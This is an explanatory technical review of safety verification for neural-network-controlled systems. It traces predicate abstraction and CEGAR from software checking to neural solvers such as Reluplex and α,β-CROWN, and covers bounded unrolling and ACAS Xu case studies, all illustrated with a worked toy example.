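# Safety verification of neural-network-controlled systems by predicate abstraction and forward search

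## Safety of a system controlled by a neural network

Safety verification is the attempt to prove that a system can never enter a state its designers have declared unsafe. When a neural network chooses the system's actions, the proof has to cover a loop in which the network picks an action, the action changes the state, and the network picks again from the new state. Verification must determine whether any chain of such steps leads from a permitted start to an unsafe state. In 2022 Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, proposed grouping states according to which of a chosen list of conditions they satisfy, and then searching forward through the groups.

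The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises the aircraft to turn left, turn right or carry on. Its original design looks up each advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. The networks learned their rules in training, and nobody can work out those rules by reading the weights, so inspection cannot guarantee that the aircraft stay apart.

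### States, operators and non-determinism

Vinzent and colleagues describe a system by a finite list of state variables, each a whole number between two bounds. A state assigns a value to every variable. A toy system with two variables, x and y, illustrates most of what follows. Both range from 0 to 5, so the system has 36 states.

An operator is a rule for changing the state. It has a guard, which is a linear constraint such as x ≥ 1 (or several joined by "and", "or" and "not"), and an update, which computes new values from the old ones by linear expressions. Variables that the update does not assign keep their values. Each operator also has an action label, and the controller chooses only the label. The toy system has two labels with one operator each. The "dec" operator has the guard x ≥ 1 and lowers x by 1. The "wait" operator can always be applied and changes nothing.

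Labels and operators are separate because several operators may share a label. If their guards exclude one another, the effect of an action depends on the state. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, "left" moves whichever tile is beside the gap. If the guards overlap, one action can have different outcomes in the same state, which is called non-determinism. In one of the benchmarks of Vinzent and colleagues, an attempt to move a block may fail, and a second operator with the same label then leaves the block in place and adds 1 to a cost counter. The model attaches no probabilities to the two outcomes, so a proof of safety has to hold for both. The toy system has no non-determinism, but it would if dec had a second operator that left x unchanged.

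### The network as a policy

A policy is a function that picks one action label for each state, regardless of earlier states. A run is a sequence of states in which each state after the first results from applying an operator to the previous one. The operator's guard must hold in that previous state, and its label must be the one the policy picks there. If no operator with the chosen label has a guard that holds, the run stops. A state is reachable if some run from a start state arrives at it.

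The policy is a feed-forward network, which passes numbers through its layers in one direction. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, with fixed weights, and adds a constant. A neuron in a hidden layer (one between input and output) then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The input layer has one entry per state variable. The output layer, which applies no ReLU, has one neuron per action label, and the policy picks the label with the highest output.

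The toy network has a single hidden neuron, which computes ReLU(x − y). The output for dec is that value, and the output for wait is the constant 0.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, ReLU(x − y) is either 0 or at least 1. The network therefore picks dec exactly when x ≥ y + 1, and the two outputs never tie. It also never picks dec when the guard forbids it, because x ≥ y + 1 implies x ≥ 1. From x = 5 and y = 2 the run goes like this:

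| Step | x | y | Output for dec | Output for wait | Action picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | dec |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | dec |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | dec |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | wait |

From then on the system waits forever at x = 2.

This network is easy to read only because someone chose its weights to make it so. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) gives a three-neuron network that contains the same ReLU(x − y) term and computes the larger of two numbers. He then replaces the weights with values like 0.33 and 1.13, which are typical of training. The new network maps (3, 2) to 3.049 and (4, 9) to 9.026. Both outputs are close to the larger input, but two samples do not show how large the error can get elsewhere, and it is hard to tell from the weights. The policies in Vinzent and colleagues' experiments are much larger, with two hidden layers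 of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each.

### The safety question

The start condition is a constraint that describes the states in which a run may begin, and the unsafe condition is a constraint that describes the states it must never reach. The policy is safe if no run, however long, leads from a start state to an unsafe state.

For the toy system, let the start condition be x = 5 and the unsafe condition be x ≤ y − 1. Since y is free, there are six start states. If actions could be chosen freely, the system could reach an unsafe state by repeating dec until x drops below y. The network stops at x = y, so its runs visit 21 of the 36 states, and the 15 they miss are exactly the unsafe ones. The system is therefore safe because of the policy, and an analysis that ignored the network would raise a false alarm.

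### What an SMT solver answers

Checking states one by one works when there are 36. For larger systems, the method relies on an SMT solver, which can reason about many states at once. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, Barrett and Tinelli define an SMT solver as any program that tries to determine whether formulas of some class are satisfiable in some theory. The theory fixes what the symbols mean. In integer arithmetic, for example, "+" and "≤" have their usual meanings, and a formula is satisfiable if some choice of integers for its variables makes it true.

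Suppose someone wants to know whether the toy network ever picks dec when x ≤ y. The formula joins these constraints by "and":

- 0 ≤ x ≤ 5 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 5
- h = x − y if x − y ≥ 0, and h = 0 otherwise
- h > 0.5
- x ≤ y

The second line encodes the hidden neuron, and the third makes dec the winning action. The solver returns "unsat", meaning that no values satisfy all the constraints together. This one result covers all 21 states with x ≤ y. Without the last line, the solver returns "sat" and can give values that satisfy the remaining constraints, such as x = 5 and y = 2. To describe a step, the formula needs a second copy of the variables for the next state. The update of dec then becomes x′ = x − 1 and y′ = y.

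An SMT solver can also return a third answer, "unknown". According to *SMT Solver Outputs*, a page from the manual of the solver cvc5, this means that the solver could not determine whether the formula is satisfiable, either because its procedure is incomplete for formulas of that kind or because it hit a limit on time or memory. A safety proof has to treat an "unknown" step as one that the system might take.

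### Too many states and too many cases

This problem has two difficulties. The first is the number of states, which multiplies with every variable. Ten variables with the toy system's range would give about 60 million states. One of the benchmarks of Vinzent and colleagues, in which a truck carries 15 packages along a road with ten locations, has more than 11.7 million start states alone. When they tried to follow the policy from every start state and list every state it reached, the program ran out of its 4 gigabytes of memory on every benchmark except a small racetrack. It ran out even on a six-block puzzle with only 202 start states, because moves may fail and a counter for each failure multiplies the states that can be reached.

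The second difficulty is the number of cases inside the network. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so each neuron has two cases, and a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Each combination is an ordinary system of linear constraints, which solvers handle quickly. But the ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. Many combinations are impossible because their cases contradict each other or the input range. A good solver discards these in bulk, but it is not guaranteed to be able to. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so every known algorithm needs exponential time on the worst instances. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and identified the number of ReLU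 neurons as the source of the hardness.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that the problem stays NP-complete even when no layer has more than four neurons. They also studied such networks run repeatedly on their own output, as in a control loop. Deciding whether the loop reaches a given region is NEXP-complete, a much harder class, when the step limit is written in binary, because a short binary numeral can stand for an enormous number of steps. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. The undecidability proof stores the tape of a Turing machine in the digits of a real number, so it depends on states with unlimited precision. Systems with bounded whole-number variables have finitely many states, so their safety question always has a computable answer, but finding it can require too much computation.

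### Why sampled runs are not a proof

The obvious alternative, running the system many times, proves safety only if the runs cover every possible behaviour. For the toy system, six runs would be enough, since they cover all the start states and each run soon settles into waiting. For a larger system, a sample of runs leaves the rest unexamined. Developers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues objected that no number of such tests can rule out faulty behaviour between the sampled points.

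In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions to find encounters in which the networks let two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. The search usually took less than a minute, and the encounters were unsafe even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Bak and Tran also measured how often random simulation would find unsafe encounters, using 100 batches of 1.5 million runs for each of two situations. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 unsafe runs on average, so testing would have caught the problem. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, or seven unsafe runs in 150 million, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none.

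If N independent runs all end safely, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence, or two in a million for a batch of this size. Bak and Tran observed a rate of about one in 21 million for converging aircraft, which is well below that bound, yet the system is unsafe. The bound also holds only for the mix of encounters that the tester sampled. In the converging case, the fastest protected aircraft in any unsafe simulated run flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964.1 feet per second.

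### Why single decisions are not enough

Solvers can check one decision of a network for a whole region of inputs, which sampling cannot do. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never output "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call such single-decision checks step-wise verification and consider them the most mature part of the field. They also point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety over a long run, because small errors accumulate.

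In one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, a slow aircraft meets a fast intruder. The network orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. It is hard to name a decision in that run that a step-wise check would reject. In another encounter, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back. Whether a turn is dangerous depends on where the aircraft will be many seconds later, which depends on the flight dynamics and on all the advisories in between. A step-wise check can also report a harmless fault if the network chooses badly in a state that no run ever reaches.

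Facts about single steps can prove a system safe if they concern a condition that every step preserves. In the toy system, x ≥ y is such a condition. It holds at the start, where x = 5. The action wait preserves it, and the network picks dec only when x ≥ y + 1, after which x is still at least y. No state with x ≥ y is unsafe, so the toy system is safe for runs of any length. For a policy with dozens of trained neurons, finding such a condition is the hard part. Predicate abstraction builds one from simpler conditions. People used it to check ordinary software long before applying it to neural networks.

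## Predicate abstraction before neural networks, 1997 to 2009

Graf and Saidi introduced predicate abstraction in 1997 in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*, which used it to verify programs with infinitely many states. Earlier methods for such programs required the user to write a simplified version of every operation and prove each one correct, and a change to the program could mean repeating part of that work. Graf and Saidi's method needed only a list of predicates from the user. It then used PVS, a program that tries to prove logical statements, to build the simplified version automatically.

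### Abstract states and abstract transitions

A predicate is a condition on the state variables that is true or false in each state. Graf and Saidi allowed any condition that PVS can express, while the later work on neural networks uses only linear constraints such as x ≥ y. An abstract state assigns true or false to every predicate and represents all the concrete states that match. The single predicate x ≥ y divides the 36 states of the toy system into two abstract states, one for the 21 states where x ≥ y and one for the 15 where x < y.

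An operator gives an abstract transition from A to B if at least one concrete state in A satisfies the operator's guard and the update takes that state into B. The abstract graph is therefore an over-approximation: it contains every behaviour of the real system and possibly some that the system lacks. If the graph has no path from a start state to an unsafe state, the system has none either.

To find out whether a transition exists, a solver looks for a state v and a next state v′, both within the variables' bounds, that satisfy the following constraints together:

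- each predicate, evaluated in v, has the truth value that A gives it
- the operator's guard holds in v
- v′ is the result of applying the update to v
- each predicate, evaluated in v′, has the truth value that B gives it

Take the toy system without its network, so that nothing but the guards restricts the choice of action. To ask whether dec can lead from x ≥ y to x < y, the formula joins x ≥ y, x ≥ 1, x′ = x − 1, y′ = y and x′ < y′. It is satisfiable, for instance by x = y = 1, which dec turns into x = 0 and y = 1. The concrete state that the solver returns, here (1, 1), is the witness of the transition. The four queries for dec come out like this:

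| From | To | Result | Witness (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ y | x ≥ y | sat | (5, 2) |
| x ≥ y | x < y | sat | (1, 1) |
| x < y | x < y | sat | (1, 2) |
| x < y | x ≥ y | unsat | none |

The action wait leads from each abstract state only to itself.

### The number of queries

With n predicates there are up to 2ⁿ abstract states and 4ⁿ ordered pairs of states, and each pair needs one query per operator. For 20 predicates, that is about a million states and a trillion pairs.

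Graf and Saidi checked each predicate separately instead of going through the pairs. For a given abstract state and operator, they used PVS to try to prove that the predicate would be true after the step, or that it would be false. If PVS could prove neither, they allowed both values. The number of proof attempts grows in proportion to the number of predicates, but the result is less precise because it loses the connections between predicates.

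If the toy system has the predicates x ≥ y and x + y ≥ 9, only the states (5, 5) and (5, 4) satisfy both. From (5, 5), dec leads to (4, 5), where only the second predicate holds. From (5, 4), it leads to (4, 4), where only the first holds. The method considers each predicate separately, and each can end up true or false, so it allows all four combinations, although dec can produce only two. Any safety proof is still valid despite the extra transitions, but they can prevent the method from finding a proof.

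Graf and Saidi also searched forward from the start, computing successors only for abstract states the search had reached. Their main test was a Philips protocol that sends packets of messages over an unreliable channel and repeats each lost message up to a fixed number of times. Packets could have any length and the repeat limit could be any number, so listing the states was impossible. They took 19 predicates from the guards of the protocol's operators, so each abstract state determined whether each operator could be applied. Nineteen predicates allow 524,288 combinations, not counting the positions of sender and receiver in their programs. The search reached 475 abstract states in five hours on a workstation of the time. In earlier proofs of the protocol, people had to supply strong auxiliary facts by hand.

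### Weakest preconditions and C programs

Microsoft's SLAM toolkit applied predicate abstraction to ordinary C code. *Automatic Predicate Abstraction of C Programs* (Ball, Majumdar and colleagues, 2001) describes a tool that translates a C program into one that has the same loops and branches but only true-or-false variables, one per predicate. The tool works out how each statement changes the predicates, and a second tool explores the resulting program.

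The translation relies on weakest preconditions. The weakest precondition of a condition for a given statement is the least demanding requirement that, if it holds before the statement runs, guarantees the condition afterwards. For an assignment to an ordinary variable, computing it only requires replacing the variable in the condition with the assigned expression. For the statement x := x + 1 and the condition x < 5, this gives x + 1 < 5, or x < 4. In the toy system, the weakest precondition of x ≥ y under the update of dec is x − 1 ≥ y, or x ≥ y + 1, which is exactly the condition under which the toy network picks dec.

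The weakest precondition may not be on the list of predicates. Suppose the list contains only x < 5 and x = 2, and the statement is again x := x + 1. The weakest precondition for x < 5 is x < 4, which is not on the list. But x = 2 implies x < 4, so if x = 2 was true before the statement, x < 5 is true afterwards. If x < 5 was already false, it stays false. In all other cases the translated program may set x < 5 to either true or false.

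Finding such implications can take many prover calls. Each predicate can appear in a combination as it stands, negated or not at all, so 23 predicates give 3²³ combinations, about 94 billion. Ball and colleagues tried short combinations first and skipped every longer one that contained a combination they had already settled. They also skipped predicates that a statement could not affect, and stored the prover's results for reuse. With these reductions, a floppy-disk driver of 6,500 lines and 23 predicates needed 5,509 prover calls. They could also limit combinations to three predicates, which loses some precision but was usually good enough in their experience.

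A program's length was a poor predictor of how many prover calls the translator made. A 73-line program that reverses a list twice took 26,769 calls, because any two of its pointers might refer to the same piece of memory and the translator had to allow for every case.

### Spurious paths and refinement

An abstract path to an unsafe state does not prove that the system is unsafe. If the toy system without its network keeps the unsafe condition x ≤ y − 1 but every run now begins at x = 5 and y = 0, the system is safe, because y stays at 0 and x cannot fall below 0. With the single predicate x ≥ y, however, the abstract graph has a dec transition from the initial abstract state to the unsafe one. Its witness is (1, 1), a state that no run from (5, 0) visits. An abstract path that no concrete run follows is called spurious.

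The standard remedy is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), gave the full account of a method that they had first presented in 2000. For a safety question, it works as follows:

1. Build a first abstraction from the conditions that appear in the program and in the property.
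2. Search it for a path to an unsafe state. If there is none, the system is safe.
3. Otherwise, try to follow the path in the concrete system. If a concrete run follows it to an unsafe state, report that run as an error.
4. If not, split an abstract state so that the path disappears, and return to step 2.

The abstract state to split is the last one on the path that concrete runs can still reach. It contains "dead-end" states, which those runs reach but cannot leave by the next abstract step, and "bad" states, which can take that step but which no run reaches along this path. The split has to separate the two kinds. In the toy example, the dead-end state is (5, 0) and the bad states are the five from (1, 1) to (5, 5) where x = y, so the predicate y ≤ 0 separates them. From the group where x ≥ y and y ≤ 0, dec and wait now lead only back to the same group, so the next search proves the system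 safe.

Other predicates work less well. The weakest precondition x ≥ y + 1 also separates (5, 0) from the five bad states, but it leaves a longer spurious path, in which one dec leads from x ≥ y + 1 to x = y and a second leads to x < y. Adding x ≥ y + 2 removes that path but leaves a spurious path of three steps. Whether the loop succeeds depends heavily on which predicates it adds. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split that gives the smallest new abstraction is NP-hard, so they used a fast procedure that finds an adequate one. On a Fujitsu circuit design of about 10,000 lines, which two other verification tools could not handle, their tool found a subtle error and needed three refinements to verify the design.

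### Lazy abstraction

In its basic form, the CEGAR loop builds a new abstraction after every refinement and uses every predicate everywhere. Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2002) avoided both in *Lazy Abstraction*. Their tool, BLAST, grows a search tree from the start of a C program, and when it meets a spurious path, it adds predicates only to the part of the tree that needs them.

One of their examples is a function that takes a lock at the top of a loop and copies the variable "new" into the variable "old". It may then release the lock, and if it does, it also adds 1 to "new". The loop repeats while the two variables differ, and the function releases the lock after the loop. If BLAST tracks only whether the function holds the lock, it finds a path that releases the lock inside the loop, leaves the loop and releases the lock again, which is an error. No real run does this, because a run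 that releases the lock inside the loop also changes "new", so the variables differ and the loop repeats.

To detect this, BLAST works backwards from the error and computes the weakest precondition at each point. It stops where the result contradicts what the forward search has established, a point Henzinger and colleagues call the pivot. The theorem prover's proof of the contradiction involves the condition new = old, so BLAST adds this predicate from the pivot onwards and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged. Another branch of the function needs a different predicate, and BLAST tracks each predicate only in the branch that needs it.

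The savings vary with the program. A 370-line driver needed 28 predicates in total but no more than 18 at any one point, which reduces the possible combinations there from 268 million to 262,144. A floppy-disk driver of 6,473 lines needed five, all active at once. Henzinger and colleagues computed successors with the same predicate-by-predicate shortcut as Graf and Saidi. It was much faster than the exact computation and still precise enough to prove every property they tested.

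Refinement is not guaranteed to end. A system with finitely many states allows only finitely many splits, but C programs in general have no such limit, and Henzinger and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always decide whether some finite list of predicates is enough. Ball and colleagues nevertheless reported that the SLAM loop had ended on every Windows driver they had analysed. They attributed this partly to the properties they checked, which depended on data in simple ways.

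### Implicit abstraction

Instead of asking about one pair of abstract states at a time, a tool can describe all abstract transitions in a single formula. Cimatti, Dubrovin and colleagues (2009), in *Structure-aware computation of predicate abstraction*, write it in essentially this form, where R(v, v′) means that the system can step from v to v′, and Pᵢ and Pᵢ′ are the truth values of the predicate pᵢ before and after the step:

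∃ v, v′ : R(v, v′) ∧ ⋀ᵢ (Pᵢ ⇔ pᵢ(v)) ∧ ⋀ᵢ (Pᵢ′ ⇔ pᵢ(v′))

To get the abstract graph from this formula, a solver has to eliminate v and v′, leaving only the truth values. It may have to list every combination of truth values for which a concrete step exists, and there can be as many as 4ⁿ.

Implicit predicate abstraction, a technique from the same year, skips the elimination and never builds the graph. It represents an abstract path as a series of concrete steps that need not join up. Between two steps, the path may jump from the state it has reached to any other state that gives every predicate the same truth value. For two steps the formula is:

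R(v₀, v₁) ∧ ⋀ᵢ (pᵢ(v₁) ⇔ pᵢ(w₁)) ∧ R(w₁, v₂)

In the toy example with the single predicate x ≥ y, dec leads from (5, 0) to (4, 0), the path jumps to (1, 1), and dec leads on to the unsafe state (0, 1). Adding the predicate y ≤ 0 forbids the jump, because the predicate holds in (4, 0) but not in (1, 1). The new predicate only gives the solver one more constraint per jump, so refinement does not require a new graph.

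A formula of this kind covers only paths of a fixed length, but a proof of safety has to cover paths of every length. The original algorithm therefore also used k-induction, which shows that the first k states of every path from a start state are safe and that k safe states in a row are never followed by an unsafe one. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues later combined the technique with IC3, an algorithm that searches for conditions that every step preserves, in *IC3 Modulo Theories via Implicit Predicate Abstraction*. The combined algorithm looks for these conditions among combinations of the predicates.

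### Short guards and updates

All these methods assume that guards and updates are short formulas. The query for dec has only a few constraints, and a prover can handle thousands of queries of that size. Short guards also supply useful predicates, as they did for the Philips protocol, and substituting a short update into a short condition gives another short condition.

A neural policy does not fit this assumption. In principle, existing tools could treat "the network picks dec" as one more condition in the guard of dec, but Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), point out that standard tools are not designed for a guard that contains a choice between two cases for every neuron. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons adds 128 such choices to every query that involves the policy. The guard also offers no obvious predicates,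 because even a neuron in the first layer switches cases according to a weighted sum of all the state variables.

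## Solvers for single network decisions and first multi-step proofs, 2017 to 2021

A program could answer a question about a network's output by solving one system of linear constraints for each combination of ReLU cases. General-purpose SMT solvers end up doing much the same when given a network as a formula. This is practical only for very small networks. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues tested on the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, delays choosing a neuron's case for as long as it can, and for many neurons it never has to choose.

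### Repairing a solution step by step

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programming. Linear programming usually means finding the best solution to a set of linear constraints, but for a yes-or-no question any solution is enough. The simplex method starts with some value for every variable, here 0, and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Repairing one constraint may violate another, which then needs repair too. If a constraint is violated and no variable in it can move in the direction needed to repair it, the constraints have no solution.

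Reluplex represents each hidden neuron with two variables, b for the weighted sum that enters the neuron and f for the value that leaves it. The simplex method treats b and f as unrelated numbers. Reluplex also checks whether f = max(b, 0), and if not, changes one of them to make it so.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input v, two hidden neurons and one output y. The first neuron receives v and the second receives −v, so the equations are b₁ = v, b₂ = −v and y = f₁ + f₂. The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. The search goes like this:

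| Step | Repair | v | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Next violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y ≥ 0.5 |
| 1 | raise y and f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ = max(b₁, 0) |
| 2 | raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ = v |
| 3 | raise v | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ = −v |
| 4 | lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

The answer is "sat", with v = 0.5. In this solution the first neuron passes its input on and the second outputs 0, but the solver found it without trying out any cases.

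### Splitting and bounds

Repairs can repeat endlessly, because fixing a pair may break an equation, and fixing that equation may break the pair again. After five repairs to the same pair, Reluplex splits the problem into two copies, one for each case of the neuron. One copy gets the constraint b ≥ 0, so that f = b, and the other gets b ≤ 0, so that f = 0. The original problem has a solution if either copy does. Both copies may need further splits, so the worst case is still 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons, but Reluplex splits only the neurons that repairs do not settle.

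Bounds on the variables can make a split unnecessary. Suppose z is the sum of terms cⱼxⱼ, and each xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. Then z cannot be smaller than the value it takes when every xⱼ with a positive weight is at its lower bound and every xⱼ with a negative weight is at its upper bound:

z ≥ Σ (cⱼ > 0) cⱼlⱼ + Σ (cⱼ < 0) cⱼuⱼ

Swapping l and u gives the upper bound. The hidden neuron of the toy network receives x − y, which lies between −5 and 5 over all states, so both cases are possible. If a query covers only states with x ≥ 3 and y ≤ 2, the lower bound is 3 − 2 = 1, and the solver can replace ReLU(x − y) with x − y. If it covers only states with x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2, the upper bound is 1 − 2 = −1, and the neuron's output is 0.

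Each split adds a bound, which can fix the cases of other neurons. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the neurons in the ACAS Xu networks was often enough to fix all the others.

If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current combination of cases is impossible. Reluplex then traces the contradiction to the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused it, Reluplex can undo the last three without working through their remaining cases.

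### Run times of Reluplex

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple, satisfiable problems about two of the ACAS Xu networks. Each solver had four hours per problem. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial program for linear and mixed-integer optimisation, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, seven in less than ten seconds each and the other in 93 seconds.

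Harder properties took much longer. Two properties state that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, and proving them took an average of 11 minutes and 5 minutes per network. Another property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in an average of 2.7 hours each and ran out of time on the other four. Proving one property of a single network took 50 hours. Reluplex also took 11 hours to find an input for which a network's advice disagreed with the original table, a fault that simulations had also shown.

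Solving time matters for predicate abstraction because it needs many queries. The SLAM toolkit made 5,509 prover calls to translate a floppy-disk driver. At five minutes per call, they would take 19 days.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, appeared in 2019. Like Reluplex, it turns a question about a network into constraints and searches for a solution, but it accepts more kinds of activation function and network layout. It reduces the search by analyzing the whole network as well as single constraints, and it can divide the work among several processors.

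### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared solvers for questions of this kind. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026, and Marabou was not ranked in either year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked thirteen, with α,β-CROWN ahead of vibecheck, a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

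α,β-CROWN works mainly with bounds. It expresses them as linear functions of the input and carries them through the network layer by layer on a graphics processor. The two-neuron network above shows why linear functions are better than plain numbers. Suppose the input v lies between −1 and 1, and the task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each hidden neuron outputs at most 1, so adding the two numbers gives an upper bound of 2, which is not enough. But between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(b) never rises above the straight line (b + 1)/2. The first neuron therefore outputs at most (v + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − v)/2. In the sum, v cancels, leaving an upper bound of 1, which proves the claim without a split. If the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits neurons or the input region and computes new bounds for each part.

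The networks in the competition have grown to up to 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. The benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 questions and a total time limit of six hours, which averages less than two minutes per question.

Most of these questions still concern a single decision. A question about two consecutive decisions of a controller has to apply the network twice, and according to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's original file format could not express a property that applies the same network more than once. Its replacement, introduced in 2026, removed this restriction.

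### One copy of the network per step

Katz and colleagues had suggested next proving that aircraft that follow the networks' advisories avoid collisions. That requires a method for the whole loop of network and environment. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues knew of no earlier method for such loops. Their 2018 paper, *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, puts several steps of the loop into one formula.

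They use mixed-integer linear programming, in which all constraints are linear but some variables may take only whole-number values. For each neuron, a variable δ that is either 0 or 1 selects the case. If z is the weighted sum that enters the neuron, h is its output and M is a constant larger than any possible size of z, the constraints are:

- h ≥ z
- h ≤ z + Mδ
- h ≥ 0
- h ≤ M(1 − δ)

When δ = 0, the first two constraints force h = z, and the third then gives z ≥ 0. When δ = 1, the last two force h = 0, and the first then gives z ≤ 0.

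To cover n steps, the formula contains n copies of the network and n copies of the environment's rules. The state that one step produces is the input to the next. Writing Step for one copy of the network followed by one copy of the environment, the formula is:

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ∧ Unsafe(sₙ)

This is called unrolling the system, and using such formulas to search for an unsafe run of limited length is called bounded model checking. For two steps of the toy system, the formula has six state variables (x and y in three successive states) and two copies of the hidden neuron, each with its own δ. A solution gives values for all states s₀ to sₙ and is an actual run, so unrolling produces no spurious paths. An "unsat" result proves only that the system is not in an unsafe state after exactly n steps, so a proof for the first eight steps needs eight such formulas.

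### The cost of unrolling

Akintunde and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that a network has to keep upright by applying torque. The state is the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and each step lasts 0.05 seconds. The equations of motion contain a sine, which is not linear, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate the non-linear parts and put these networks into the formula. The results therefore hold for an approximate pendulum, and the approximation matters more as the number of steps grows.

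One single-step query checked whether the pendulum, when leaning left and moving further left, could exceed a given leftward speed after the network's next action. The solver found a case in which it did, because the network pushed slightly the wrong way. The mirror-image query for the right side was unsatisfiable. Because the task is symmetric, this difference showed that training had given the controller an unwanted bias.

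For several steps, the pendulum started near the upright position, possibly leaning and moving to the right, and the query asked whether it could still lean by more than a given angle after n steps. Akintunde and colleagues tried four angles for each n:

| Steps | Simulated time | Solver time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 0.06 s |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 0.16 to 0.26 s |
| 4 | 0.2 s | 1.5 to 2.2 s |
| 6 | 0.3 s | 17 to 20 s |
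| 8 | 0.4 s | 77 to 150 s |

Going from four steps to eight only doubles the size of the formula, but the solver time grew by a factor of 38 to 89, depending on the angle, because the number of possible cases grows much faster. Each step adds about 246 binary variables, so eight steps have 1,968, and in the worst case the solver has to check every combination for one step with every combination for the next. It rules out most of these combinations through bounds, but the bounds tend to get weaker along the run. The start condition confines the first state to a small region. The bounds on each later state are derived from those on the state before, so any slack carries over and the bounds fix fewer neurons.

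Among the lean angles published as round fractions of π, the smallest was π/500, and its query time rose from 18 seconds at six steps to 100 seconds at eight. The largest was π/70, and its query time roughly doubled with each step from the sixth onwards. If it kept doubling, a query about one second of motion, or 20 steps, would take more than three days.

Akintunde and colleagues also described a procedure for runs of any length. It computes the set of states that the system can reach in at most n steps, for increasing n, and stops when another step adds no new states. With real-valued variables, it may never stop. Their experiments covered only fixed numbers of steps. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* extended the work in 2019 to recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, and to a wider range of properties that describe how a run develops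 over time.

### A robot with a laser range sensor

Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, replaced the long formula with a finite graph. Their method is closer to predicate abstraction than any other early work on neural controllers. They consider a robot that moves in a flat workspace with straight walls and obstacles. Its LiDAR sensor uses laser beams to measure the distance to the nearest surface in each of N evenly spaced directions. A ReLU network computes a control input u, such as an acceleration, from these measurements. The state x then changes by a linear rule, x′ = Ax + Bu, where x contains the robot's position and possibly other quantities such as velocity.

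The task is to find start states from which the robot never hits an obstacle or the edge of the workspace, however long it runs. A collision means that the robot is inside an obstacle at a time step, so the definition does not cover its path between steps. The sensor must keep a fixed heading, as on a drone that moves without turning.

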